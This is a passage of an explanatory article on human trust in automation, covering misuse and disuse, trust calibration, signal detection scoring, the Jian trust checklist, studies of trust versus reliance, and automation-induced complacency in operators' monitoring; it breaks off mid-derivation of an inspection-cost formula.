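# Trust in automation and its effects on monitoring, situation awareness, decisions and the detection of deception

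## What are trust, use, misuse and disuse of automation?

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of that person's work. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, began studying it because operators make two opposite mistakes. They rely on automation that is getting the work wrong, or they reject automation that would have done it well. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Lee and See define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes", which includes autopilots,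 alarms and programs that give advice.

A laboratory task helps distinguish these terms. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a task in which a student looks at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a military base, for three quarters of a second each. About half of them contain one soldier in camouflage. A program called the contrast detector scans each photograph for contrasts that suggest a human being, and the screen then shows "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The student then says whether there was a soldier, with no time limit. She knows from the start that the detector is right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on her group.

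A student's opinion of the detector can differ from how she uses its answers. She may think well of it but overrule it because she clearly saw a helmet on this slide, or think little of it but follow it because the picture went by too fast for her to see anything. Lee and See use the word trust only for what she thinks. They define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter. A student who could see every soldier would have no uncertainty, and one who lost nothing by a wrong answer would not be vulnerable.

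The most widely used definition at the time, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and a few writers made it the act of putting oneself at risk. Lee and See object that workload and the operator's confidence in her own skill also shape behaviour, and that a definition which doesn't separate trust from behaviour hides their influence. Such a definition would also make it pointless to ask whether trust affects behaviour. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the last step. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. So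 trust, in Lee and See's words, "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance".

Dependence is the general term for leaving a task to automation or acting on its output. Its two forms are easiest to see with an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is refraining from acting or checking while it is silent. The owner of a smoke alarm that goes off whenever they make toast will soon stop complying with it, but may still rely on its silence and sleep without checking for fire. Lee and See use "reliance" for every kind of dependence, as is common in the literature on AI advice.

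### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Most later work starts from the four categories that Parasuraman and Riley (1997) set out in *Humans and Automation*. Use means that the operator voluntarily switches the automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk influence use, but these factors interact and operators differ greatly. Parasuraman and Riley therefore think it hard to predict whether a given operator will use a given system. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a review of research on self-driving cars, counts 14 interrelated factors in their model, some supported by data and some hypothetical.

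Misuse is depending on automation more than its performance warrants. It leads to failures of monitoring, where nobody is watching when the system goes wrong, and to biased decisions, where the operator relies on the system's output instead of other evidence. Parasuraman and Riley write that people's other work, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how conspicuously it displays its state all affect how well people monitor it. Only some of these are plausible causes of trust, since an overloaded operator may neglect a system that she doesn't trust at all.

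Disuse is the failure to use automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are the usual cause. Designers have to trade false alarms against missed events, and they often do so without considering how rare the event is. Operators who have answered many false alarms then stop responding. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, Parasuraman and Riley collected many real incidents in which people ignored warnings they had come to distrust, with disastrous results.

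The last category, abuse, occurs when designers automate functions, or managers install the automation, without due regard for the effects on human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, and the causes they list suggest how. If a designer automates every routine function but makes the display inconspicuous, and a manager then fills the operator's free time with other duties, the operator may monitor the machine poorly. A designer who sets an alarm to miss nothing, whatever the rate of false alarms, may encourage disuse.

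Managers can also require people to use automation. In January 1996, after Washington's Metrorail had eliminated routine manual driving, a train ran past a station platform, continued for about 470 feet and struck a standing train, killing the moving train's operator. A driver under such a rule depends on the automation whether or not he trusts it. For current AI systems, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists conditions that fit the category of abuse quite well. These include interfaces without friction and organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative, which both suggest to users that checking is impossible or unnecessary.

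The soldier-spotting experiments produced both misuse and disuse with much the same detector. Dzindolet and colleagues found that when students saw the detector's answer before giving their own, the probability of error was 0.27 on slides where the detector was wrong and 0.13 on slides where it was right. The pattern held whether the detector was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. In other studies, the students answered before seeing the detector's answer. At the end, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides, and had to choose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% chose their own.

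Dzindolet and colleagues explain the reversal by timing. When the aid's answer arrives first, students can skip the effort of looking. Mosier and Skitka had named this use of an aid's output in place of seeking and weighing other information automation bias. The evidence for the explanation is indirect, as Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge, because the two sets of studies also differed in the decision: students made 200 separate judgements in one and a single bet in the other. In one of the experiments, 23% of the students wrote that they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves, but much of the disuse occurred without any mention of trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) names two causes that need not involve trust. Operators may not realise that they can choose between automated and manual control, or they may misjudge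 the value of each option.

Researchers measure misuse against different standards. For Dzindolet and colleagues, an operator misuses an aid when she relies on it but would do better by ignoring it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure dependence on AI advice, counts each acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance and each rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. The two standards can give different results. Suppose a student who gets 75% of slides right on her own works with the 90% detector and cannot tell when it is wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time. If she does, then by Dzindolet and colleagues' standard she never misuses it, but by the review's standard she over-relies on it for one slide in ten.

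This matters for the figures above because Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse by the first standard but measure it by something close to the second. Their 0.27 does not establish that the students followed the detector too much, or even that they followed it on those slides, since a student and the program can independently miss a well-hidden soldier.

Whether misuse (over-reliance) or disuse (under-reliance) is more common seems to depend on the setting, so accounts of AI advice that treat over-reliance as the only danger are incomplete. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering quiz questions together, still uses the 1997 distinction between the two. It cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance on AI to be more common, and work by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI system's wrong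 suggestions.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the information behind trust in automation into performance, process and purpose, categories they carried over from research on trust between people. Performance is what the automation does and how well. Process is the algorithms and operations that govern how it works. Purpose is why its designers built it. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* matches performance to competence, process to consistent conduct and purpose to good intentions, all qualities for which people trust each other.

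The student at the screen knows the detector's accuracy (performance). She also knows that it looks for contrasts (process), from which she might guess that it will do badly on soldiers whose camouflage matches the grass. The experimenters have told her that the program was written to assist her (purpose). Trust based on performance alone assumes that the machine will keep performing as it has. Someone who understands the process has grounds for predicting where the machine will fail, even if it has not failed there before. Purpose matters when a system might serve someone else's ends.

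Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well trust matches a system's capabilities, as distinct from how high the trust is. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust and may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them is distrust and may lead to disuse. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and modes or to the system as a whole. Resolution would be poor if students with the 60% detector and students with the 90% detector reported nearly the same trust. A pilot's trust is specific if the pilot trusts an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land.

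Definitions sometimes assume a link between trust and misuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* surveys several disciplines and treats it as common ground that overreliance emerges from misaligned trust or expectations. This may be true in most cases, but it is an empirical claim, and the cases of the Metrorail driver and the overloaded operator give reason to test it.

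A later review by Hoff and Bashir (2015), also titled *Trust in Automation*, examines where trust comes from. It covers 127 experimental studies published between January 2002 and June 2013 and finds three layers of variation in trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which differs with age, culture and personality. Situational trust varies with conditions at the time, such as the weather a driver faces or the driver's self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system and has an initial part, which the person brings to the first encounter, and a dynamic part, which changes during use.

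### Outcomes and how to score them

Trust in automation matters in practice mainly because it affects how well people do their work, including four outcomes covered here. Monitoring concerns whether the operator checks the automation often enough to catch its failures in time. Situation awareness is perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding them and predicting what will happen next. Decision quality concerns whether the operator follows the automation when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Deception detection is recognising that someone has deliberately falsified information, as distinct from noticing an accidental fault.

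Several of these depend on judging whether a system is working or failing, or whether a report is true or false. Researchers score such judgements with signal detection theory. The following invented counts are for a detector that is right on 90% of 200 slides.

| Detector's answer | Soldier in the slide | No soldier in the slide |
|---|---|---|
| "Present" | 90 hits | 10 false alarms |
| "Absent" | 10 misses | 90 correct rejections |
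| Total | 100 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of slides with a soldier that get the answer "present", here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. The false-alarm rate is the share of slides without a soldier that get the same answer, here 0.10. The base rate is the share of all slides that contain a soldier, here 100 out of 200, or 0.50.

The other two terms, sensitivity and response criterion, describe how the detector decides. Suppose it computes a contrast value for each photograph. Photographs with soldiers tend to have higher values than empty ones, but the two sets of values overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the two sets are, and so how well the detector can distinguish them. The response criterion is the value at which the detector switches from "absent" to "present". The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a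 proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the rates in the table, d′ = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56.

Now suppose that a designer who fears misses lowers only the criterion. Hits rise to about 95 and false alarms to about 18. The detector catches five more soldiers, but d′ is still 2.56, so it is no better at detecting them. If soldiers were rare, most of its "present" answers would be false. Parasuraman and Riley describe how a designer's caution leads to disuse by operators in this way. Improving the detector alone may not solve the problem either. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which the criterion that was best for the aid alone was not best for the aid and the human together.

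The same arithmetic applies to the student. If she trusts the detector, she may need less evidence of her own to say "present" when the detector has said "present". Her hits then go up, but so do her false alarms on slides where the detector is wrong. If a study reported only her hits, trust would wrongly appear to have made her better at seeing what is on the slides.

The usual account joins these terms in a causal chain. The automation's reliability affects the operator's trust, trust affects how far she depends on the automation and how closely she monitors it, and dependence and monitoring affect the outcomes. Lee and See give a reason for the second step, writing that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical. Other causes, including workload, self-confidence and managers' rules, enter at every step, so a strong effect of reliability on trust is little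 evidence that dependence and monitoring strongly affect outcomes. What the operator sees of the automation at work also affects her later trust. An operator who has stopped checking sees fewer of its failures, so her trust can stay high after reliability has dropped.

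## Does reported trust predict what operators do?

To find out whether trust affects behaviour, researchers have to measure the two separately. They usually measure trust with a questionnaire, most often the 12-statement checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. According to von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues, this checklist is also the most commonly used trust questionnaire in AI research, where questionnaires adapted from other fields lack validation.

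### The trust checklist

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, describe how they built the checklist for the US Air Force. Earlier questionnaires were based on theories of trust, and Jian and colleagues wanted one based on data. They collected words related to trust and distrust with the help of seven graduate students in linguistics or English, then had 120 people rate how closely 96 of the words were related to one or the other. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of 30 of the words, in all 435 pairs. Ten of them did this with trust in machines in mind. Jian and colleagues used those ten people's ratings to sort the words into clusters, and wrote 12 statements to match the clusters.

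Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, for example that the system is dependable or has integrity. Five express distrust, and the first, "The system is deceptive", stands for a cluster of words that includes "lie", "betray" and "phony". This statement complicates research on deception, because an operator who has noticed that someone tampered with her display may well call the system deceptive, which lowers her trust score. If she fills in the checklist only after the tampering, her low score may result from noticing it, so the researcher cannot treat low trust as the reason she noticed.

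The participants in these studies judged the meanings of words and did not operate a machine, so Jian and colleagues called the checklist a proposal that still needed validation. They suggested making an automated system worse and checking whether participants' ratings and their use of the system both fell. That test would be reasonable if trust and use were already known to go together, but it cannot validate the checklist for studying whether they do.

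Jian and colleagues also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, so one score can cover both. They based this on a correlation of about −0.95 between ratings for trust and for distrust across the 96 words. Correlations, written r, run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship, and the square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. But these were ratings of words, and a person can think an AI adviser highly competent while suspecting the motives of the company that sells it. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, treat the statements as two separate factors. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, analysed trust questionnaires statistically and also found two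 constructs. Two studies that both report "trust" may therefore not have measured the same thing.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested the checklist for bias and report in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that it is skewed towards positive ratings. If most operators score near the top, the checklist will distinguish poorly between them, and any correlation between their trust and their behaviour will look weaker than it is.

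### Why behaviour is not a measure of trust

Many researchers infer trust from behaviour rather than from questionnaires, using measures such as how often people accept an aid's advice, how long they leave the automation on or how often they override it. These measures don't interrupt the task, and they track changes from moment to moment. But they can't show whether trust causes behaviour, for the reason Lee and See gave against defining trust as behaviour. If a researcher defined a pilot's trust as the share of the flight for which the autopilot is on, trust and use of the autopilot would correlate perfectly because they would be the same number. On a similar measure, the Metrorail driver would get the highest possible trust score because managers had ruled out routine manual driving.

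In her doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) names several published studies that use dependence to measure trust. She objects that this treats trust and dependence as if their correlation were 1. The practice also makes studies hard to compare. For example, two experiments on whether explaining an AI system's advice raises "trust" may get different results because one counted how often people accepted the advice and the other used a questionnaire.

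### The early case for a strong link

The experiments that first suggested a strong link compared operators' trust ratings with their behaviour. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) had operators supervise a simulated industrial process, which they could leave to the automation or control by hand. They report a high positive correlation between trust and use, with operators taking manual control when they distrusted the automation. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered them, even one that had no effect on overall system performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Muir and Moray concluded that trust ratings could help predict how operators would divide the work between themselves and the machine.

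Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied operators' confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in automation. His four experiments used a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand, and they could change the mix of automatic and manual control as they went. Faults affected trust over several trials. Lee and his supervisor, Moray, published a paper under the same title in 1994. Its best-known finding is that people tend to choose automatic control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when it does not.

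Lee predicted operators' choices with a time-series model, which can allow for one trial's influence on the next. The model combined trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each operator towards or against automation, which corresponded to the operator's general attitude towards it. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers, and an experiment with different faults replicated the result. These figures are very high for psychology, but they include variance explained by self-confidence and the individual biases as well as by trust.

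A correlation across people can miss this kind of link entirely. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their trust in the automation and their self-confidence from 1 to 10, and each uses the automation whenever trust is higher. Ana rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 9, so she works by hand. Ben rates his trust at 5 and his self-confidence at 3, so he uses the automation, although he trusts it less than Ana does. If a fault then lowers his trust to 2, he will switch to manual control. The change in Ben's trust predicts his switch, but comparing his initial trust with Ana's would wrongly predict that she is more likely to use the automation.

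Something like this may have happened in the early experiments. Patton lists three correlations across people from another paper by Lee and Moray (1992), which had 18 participants. All three are slightly negative, between −0.17 and −0.23. For Muir and Moray, she lists 0.71 from the second experiment and another value of −0.16, each with six participants. If each participant counts as one data point, the 95% confidence interval for 0.71 runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, so the result is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one.

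Patton's own experiments give more recent support for the role of self-confidence. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task, and those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder for some of the time changed neither their self-confidence nor their use of the automation. In the second, participants had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Higher trust and lower self-confidence again went with more use of the automation, and use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment with the same task, perceived workload also influenced how much participants used the automation.

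### Comparing people

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low. They conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

For an earlier version of the review, in her dissertation, Patton searched the human factors literature for papers that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence through behaviour, either switching the automation on or agreeing with it. The 25 correlations averaged about 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight were negative. Patton notes that the average may be slightly too high because one paper gave a figure for its significant correlation with reliance but not for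 its non-significant correlation with compliance.

Poor measurement can also lower a correlation. If the questionnaire and the record of behaviour are both noisy, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(a × b), where a and b are the consistency of each measure, from 0 to 1. If both have a consistency of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true one of about 0.21, which is still weak.

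The average also covers very different situations. In a study by Chien and colleagues (2020), the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.30 with a lower degree of automation and 0.09 with a higher one. Trust and use were highly correlated in an experiment with a simulated air-defence task, discussed later in connection with tampered information. According to Patton's summary, Hoff and Bashir suggest that trust and dependence are less closely related when operators have little freedom to decide or can't judge how much the automation is helping them.

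Studies that find a statistically significant effect of trust don't necessarily contradict the review. Drzakowski had 253 undergraduates search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with the option of using an automatic screener, and found a significant positive effect of trust on use of the screener. With that many participants, a simple correlation of about 0.12 is significant at the usual 5% level, so a significant effect can be as weak as the link Patton found. A manager would usually learn little from operators' trust scores about which of them would depend too much on a new system.

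### The study of army aviators

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports an experiment by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory that tested the link between trust and reliance in 17 experienced army aviators, who had flown nearly 2,200 hours on average. Each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, in which they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. The aviators could hand any of these tasks to automation, which was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

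Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation (trait trust). After each trial, they filled in the Jian checklist on their trust in this system (state trust). The simulator recorded when they switched automation on unprompted and when they did so after an on-screen prompt. Ranes and colleagues call the first delegation and the second compliance. The prompts appeared when performance on a task fell below a threshold. The paper uses "reliance" to mean how long the automation was on, so the term covers dependence in general.

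Aviators with higher trait trust reported higher state trust. Neither kind of trust predicted how long the automation was on, how often aviators delegated a task or how often they complied with a prompt, and no result was close to statistical significance. Delegation varied widely by task. Aviators delegated resource management on 59 of 68 occasions and tracking on 51, but communications on only 25 and system monitoring on 24. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. Aviators who used the automation more scored higher.

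Aviators complied more when they reported a higher workload, with an average rating of 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Ranes and colleagues interpret this as a practical way of coping with limited attention. That is plausible, but reported workload was not randomly assigned, and whatever made a moment feel demanding may also have made help more attractive. Changing the order of easy and hard periods had no significant effect on use. Patton found the wider evidence on workload inconsistent. In one experiment by Chien and colleagues, for example, trust and compliance were higher under high task load, but reliance was highest under low task load.

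Seventeen aviators are too few to show that trust has no effect. Counting each aviator once, a correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.48. If the true correlation were 0.15, as in Patton's review, only about 9% of studies this small would produce a significant result, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 350 participants. The four trials per aviator add some information about state trust, but trials by the same person are not independent, and each aviator had only one trait score.

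The study is better evidence against a very strong link between reported trust and use than against a weaker one. If the true correlation were 0.7, about nine in ten studies of this size would find a significant result. The null results therefore make it unlikely that a trust questionnaire could replace a record of use in this setting. They are weaker evidence about long missions or automation that fails badly, because the trials were short and the two reliability levels were fairly close.

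### Which experiments show that trust causes use?

Even if trust and use correlated strongly across people, trust might not be the cause. People who are unsure of their own skill might both trust the automation more and use it more, or using the automation might raise trust. Patton attributes the second idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who suggested that people want to trust the things they depend on. A weak correlation doesn't prove that trust has no effect either, as Ana and Ben show. Following the same operators over time, as Lee did, removes fixed differences between people, but a fault in the controller can still lower both trust and use without one causing the other.

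Experimenters can do better by varying the automation's reliability and randomly assigning participants to the levels. Reliability should influence trust considerably. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found an average correlation of 0.41 between trust and characteristics of the automation, compared with 0.16 for characteristics of the person. In the experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

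Part of this gap may come from the questionnaires. The Jian checklist includes the statement that the system is reliable, so a participant who notices an improvement in reliability will report more trust even if she feels no safer leaving the work to the machine. Dependence is harder to change, because an operator may trust a better aid and still believe that she can do the job herself. Merritt and colleagues have studied calibration, which is how closely trust follows reliability. An operator's trust can be well calibrated without her behaviour changing to match.

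Randomly assigning reliability shows that it affects both trust and dependence, but not that it affects dependence through trust. An operator who sees a controller fail may take over at once because the tank is about to overflow, and report lower trust only when someone asks her. Patton cites several studies in which trust statistically mediated reliability's effect on dependence, meaning that trust scores accounted for some of that effect. But the experimenters assigned only reliability at random, so anything else that changed along with trust, such as the operator's estimate of how often the aid is right, could produce the same pattern.

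To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter has to change trust while keeping the automation the same. She could randomly assign drivers to two groups, tell one that a self-driving car has an excellent record and the other that it has known weaknesses, and then give both groups the same car. If the first group reports more trust and takes over less often, neither the car's performance nor the drivers' personalities can explain the difference.

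Rieger, Kugler and colleagues made a comparison of this type in an online experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task. They told each participant that the support came from an AI system, a human expert or a novice. The support was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. They measured trust as an attitude separately from trust as behaviour, so they could tell whether a description changed what people thought of an adviser without changing how they used its advice. They also measured how reliable participants thought the support was, which matters because a flattering description may change that belief too.

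The design can also be used to estimate how much trust affects use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the favourable introduction raises trust by one point on a seven-point scale and use by five percentage points. Dividing the change in use by the change in trust gives an estimated effect of five percentage points of use for each point of trust. This estimate is valid only if the introduction affects use through trust alone. If it also leads drivers to think the experimenter wants them to leave the car in control, the estimate will be too high.

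In an experiment included in Patton's review, Bowden and colleagues (2021) changed how reliable people believed the automation was, but not its actual reliability. Trust and dependence still rose and fell together. This is better evidence that trust affects dependence than a correlation across people, since the automation's actual performance did not produce the difference. But participants who believed the automation was usually right had a good reason to follow it however they felt about it, so the change in belief may have affected trust and dependence separately.

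## Does trust make operators monitor less?

An operator who has handed a task to automation still has to check on it from time to time. Trust may affect this checking more than it affects the decision to switch the automation on. Managers can require a driver to use automatic control, and a prompt can remind an aviator to use it. But nobody tells an operator when to look at each gauge, so her own attitude can have more influence on her monitoring.

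The worry that trusting operators stop checking came from aviation. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) quotes an early definition from a manual for coding pilots' incident reports, which describes complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Prinzel's example is the crash of a Northwest Airlines jet just after take-off from Detroit in August 1987, which killed 154 people. Investigators found that the crew had not used the taxi checklist to check the flaps and slats on the wings, and that the take-off warning system had failed to alert them. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation. The crew may well have trusted the warning system too much, but crews can also skip checklists because they are rushed or distracted.

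Complacency here means monitoring automation less than a stated standard requires, and therefore missing failures or noticing them late. Experimenters can easily count missed failures, but they can't call an operator complacent without a standard for adequate monitoring, which most of the early experiments lacked.

### The 1993 experiments and their successors

In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone made one of the first attempts to produce complacency in a laboratory. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, some with an aid that advised on avoiding collisions. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. According to Prinzel, participants with the aid responded slowly to the early failure but faster to the late one, which is the opposite of what growing complacency would produce.

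Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh thought the session had been too short and the participants had too little else to do. In pilots' reports, complacency tends to arise when the pilot has several jobs at once. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), they therefore gave people three jobs in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants tracked a target by hand, managed the fuel by hand, and supervised automation that was supposed to detect and correct malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. When the automation missed a malfunction, the participant had to notice it. Forty people took part in the two experiments, in four 30-minute sessions.

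The automation's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it dealt with, which Prinzel gives as 87.5% at the high level and 56.25% at the low level, or 14 and 9 out of every 16. Reliability stayed high throughout for some participants and low for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, participants with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of the automation's failures than those with variable reliability. In the second experiment, where system monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

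In the second experiment, people could readily see the failures when they had nothing else to do, so the misses in the first came from having to divide their attention. If complacency can appear within 20 minutes, Thackray and Touchstone's two-hour session was long enough for it, and they probably didn't find it because there were no competing tasks.

The simplest version of the trust explanation fits poorly with the difference in results between constant and variable reliability. Prinzel suggests trust as one possible explanation: the operator stops looking because she comes to trust the automation to correct any fault. The low-reliability automation left seven of every 16 malfunctions to the operator, and the high-reliability automation left two. People generally trust unreliable automation less, so participants with the low-reliability version should have checked it more and caught a larger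 share of its failures. But Prinzel writes that the two constant groups performed equally poorly. The variable group did better than both, although the average reliability of its automation was between theirs.

The important factor seems to have been the change in reliability. Prinzel borrows an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people who accept an impression uncritically tend to keep it when the same situation recurs. Operators have no reason to revise their first impression of automation that always behaves the same way. However, a switch every ten minutes might also draw their attention back to the gauges without changing their trust, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from this experiment.

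Later experiments confirmed that people monitor poorly under constant reliability, though their results differ on whether the level of reliability matters. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the monitoring task to the centre of the screen, in case participants had missed failures because the gauges were off to one side. Participants whose automation was constantly 87.5% reliable still monitored inefficiently, but those with variable reliability did not. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots a similar simulation at low, moderate or high reliability, after either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation. High constant reliability did increase complacency in this experiment, as the trust explanation predicts. Participants in that condition also reported less mental workload at the end than at the start, so a growing sense of overload is unlikely to explain why they missed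 failures.

All these systems failed far more often than a real autopilot does. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the test more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a session. Participants who had several tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure if it came late than if it came early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested the detection of a single failure over three sessions, in which participants also flew a simulated aircraft by hand. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which got worse as participants gained experience with the system. Performance also depended heavily on how difficult the monitoring was, and was worst on the most mentally demanding displays.

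These experiments come closer to the conditions in a cockpit, but they make it harder to separate trust from other causes. People who watch for rare signals miss many of them even without automation. In signal detection theory, a person who expects hardly any failures has a stricter response criterion, meaning that she needs stronger evidence before she reports one. A participant may therefore miss a single failure because failures are rare, regardless of how much she trusts the machine. A single failure also provides only one yes-or-no result per participant, which is little information about how closely that person was watching.

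### A model based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Both experts and novices became complacent, and simple practice did not overcome it. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model in which trust is one of several causes of complacency.

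The operator starts with some readiness to leave the automation unwatched, which Parasuraman and Manzey call complacency potential. It depends partly on the system, such as its reliability and consistency, and partly on her, including her attitude towards automation and her confidence in her own skill. This readiness has no effect if monitoring the gauges is her only task, because she has nothing else to look at. Once she also has to attend to the fuel and the tracking target, she shifts attention away from the automated gauges. She looks at them less often, or looks at them without taking in the readings. As long as the automation works, her performance doesn't suffer and may improve, since she has more time for the other two tasks. When the automation fails, she misses the malfunction, which is an omission error. With an aid that gives advice, the same inattention can produce a commission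 error, in which she follows a wrong recommendation.

When an operator skips a check, usually nothing goes wrong. She has saved some effort with no apparent harm, so she skips more checks, a process psychologists call learned carelessness. This can continue for a long time because skipping checks also keeps her from noticing failures. When she does notice one, she trusts the automation less and goes back to watching the gauges, at least for a while.

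Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested these effects of experience directly in *Misuse of automation*. Their participants supervised a process with an aid that identified faults and helped to manage them. The groups differed in how long they worked with the aid before it failed, and in whether this was their first or second failure. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that failures of the aid have stronger effects than good experiences with it. This agrees with the model, but it is little reassurance where automation is very reliable, because an operator may work for years without experiencing a failure.

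The model accounts well for the two 1993 experiments, since it predicts that differences in trust will affect monitoring only if other work competes for attention. But if almost any feature of the person, the system or the situation can contribute to complacency, the model can fit almost any result after the fact. Researchers can test it properly only if they measure complacency potential before the operator starts work, which they can do with existing questionnaires.

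*Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021), a review by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes an experiment with forty undergraduates. In two 40-minute sessions a day apart, they monitored an automated system for failures while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. Those who had scored high on complacency potential did worse at monitoring, and the experimenters concluded that personality affects whether someone becomes complacent.

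That may be so, but the high scorers also did worse at tracking, which they did entirely by hand, and a tendency to trust automation can't easily explain that. On other questionnaires, complacency potential correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with everyday lapses of attention and memory, which means it shared about half its variance with the lapses measure. Students who scored high may have been less attentive whatever they were doing.

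Self-confidence, which affected the use of automation in Lee's and Patton's experiments, seems to affect monitoring too. Prinzel found that people's confidence in their ability to monitor a system reduced the potential for complacency. However, confident participants also made less use of automation to manage their workload and were more prone to other hazardous states of mind. His report lists daydreaming, boredom and tunnelling of attention as examples of such states.

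### When is a missed failure a sign of complacency?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. An operator with several things to watch can't watch them all constantly, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible. In their view, she is complacent only if she looks at the automation less often than the best strategy requires. To show that, a researcher has to work out how often she should look and then measure how often she does.

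The following is an original example with invented figures. An operator writes reports while an automatic pump runs in the next room. Each trip to look at the pump costs her c units of lost work. The pump fails at random, at an average rate of r failures per minute, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs k units. If she looks every T minutes, the looks cost c/T per minute. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two looks, so it lasts T/2 minutes on average before she finds it, and the delays cost rkT/2 per minute. Her total cost is

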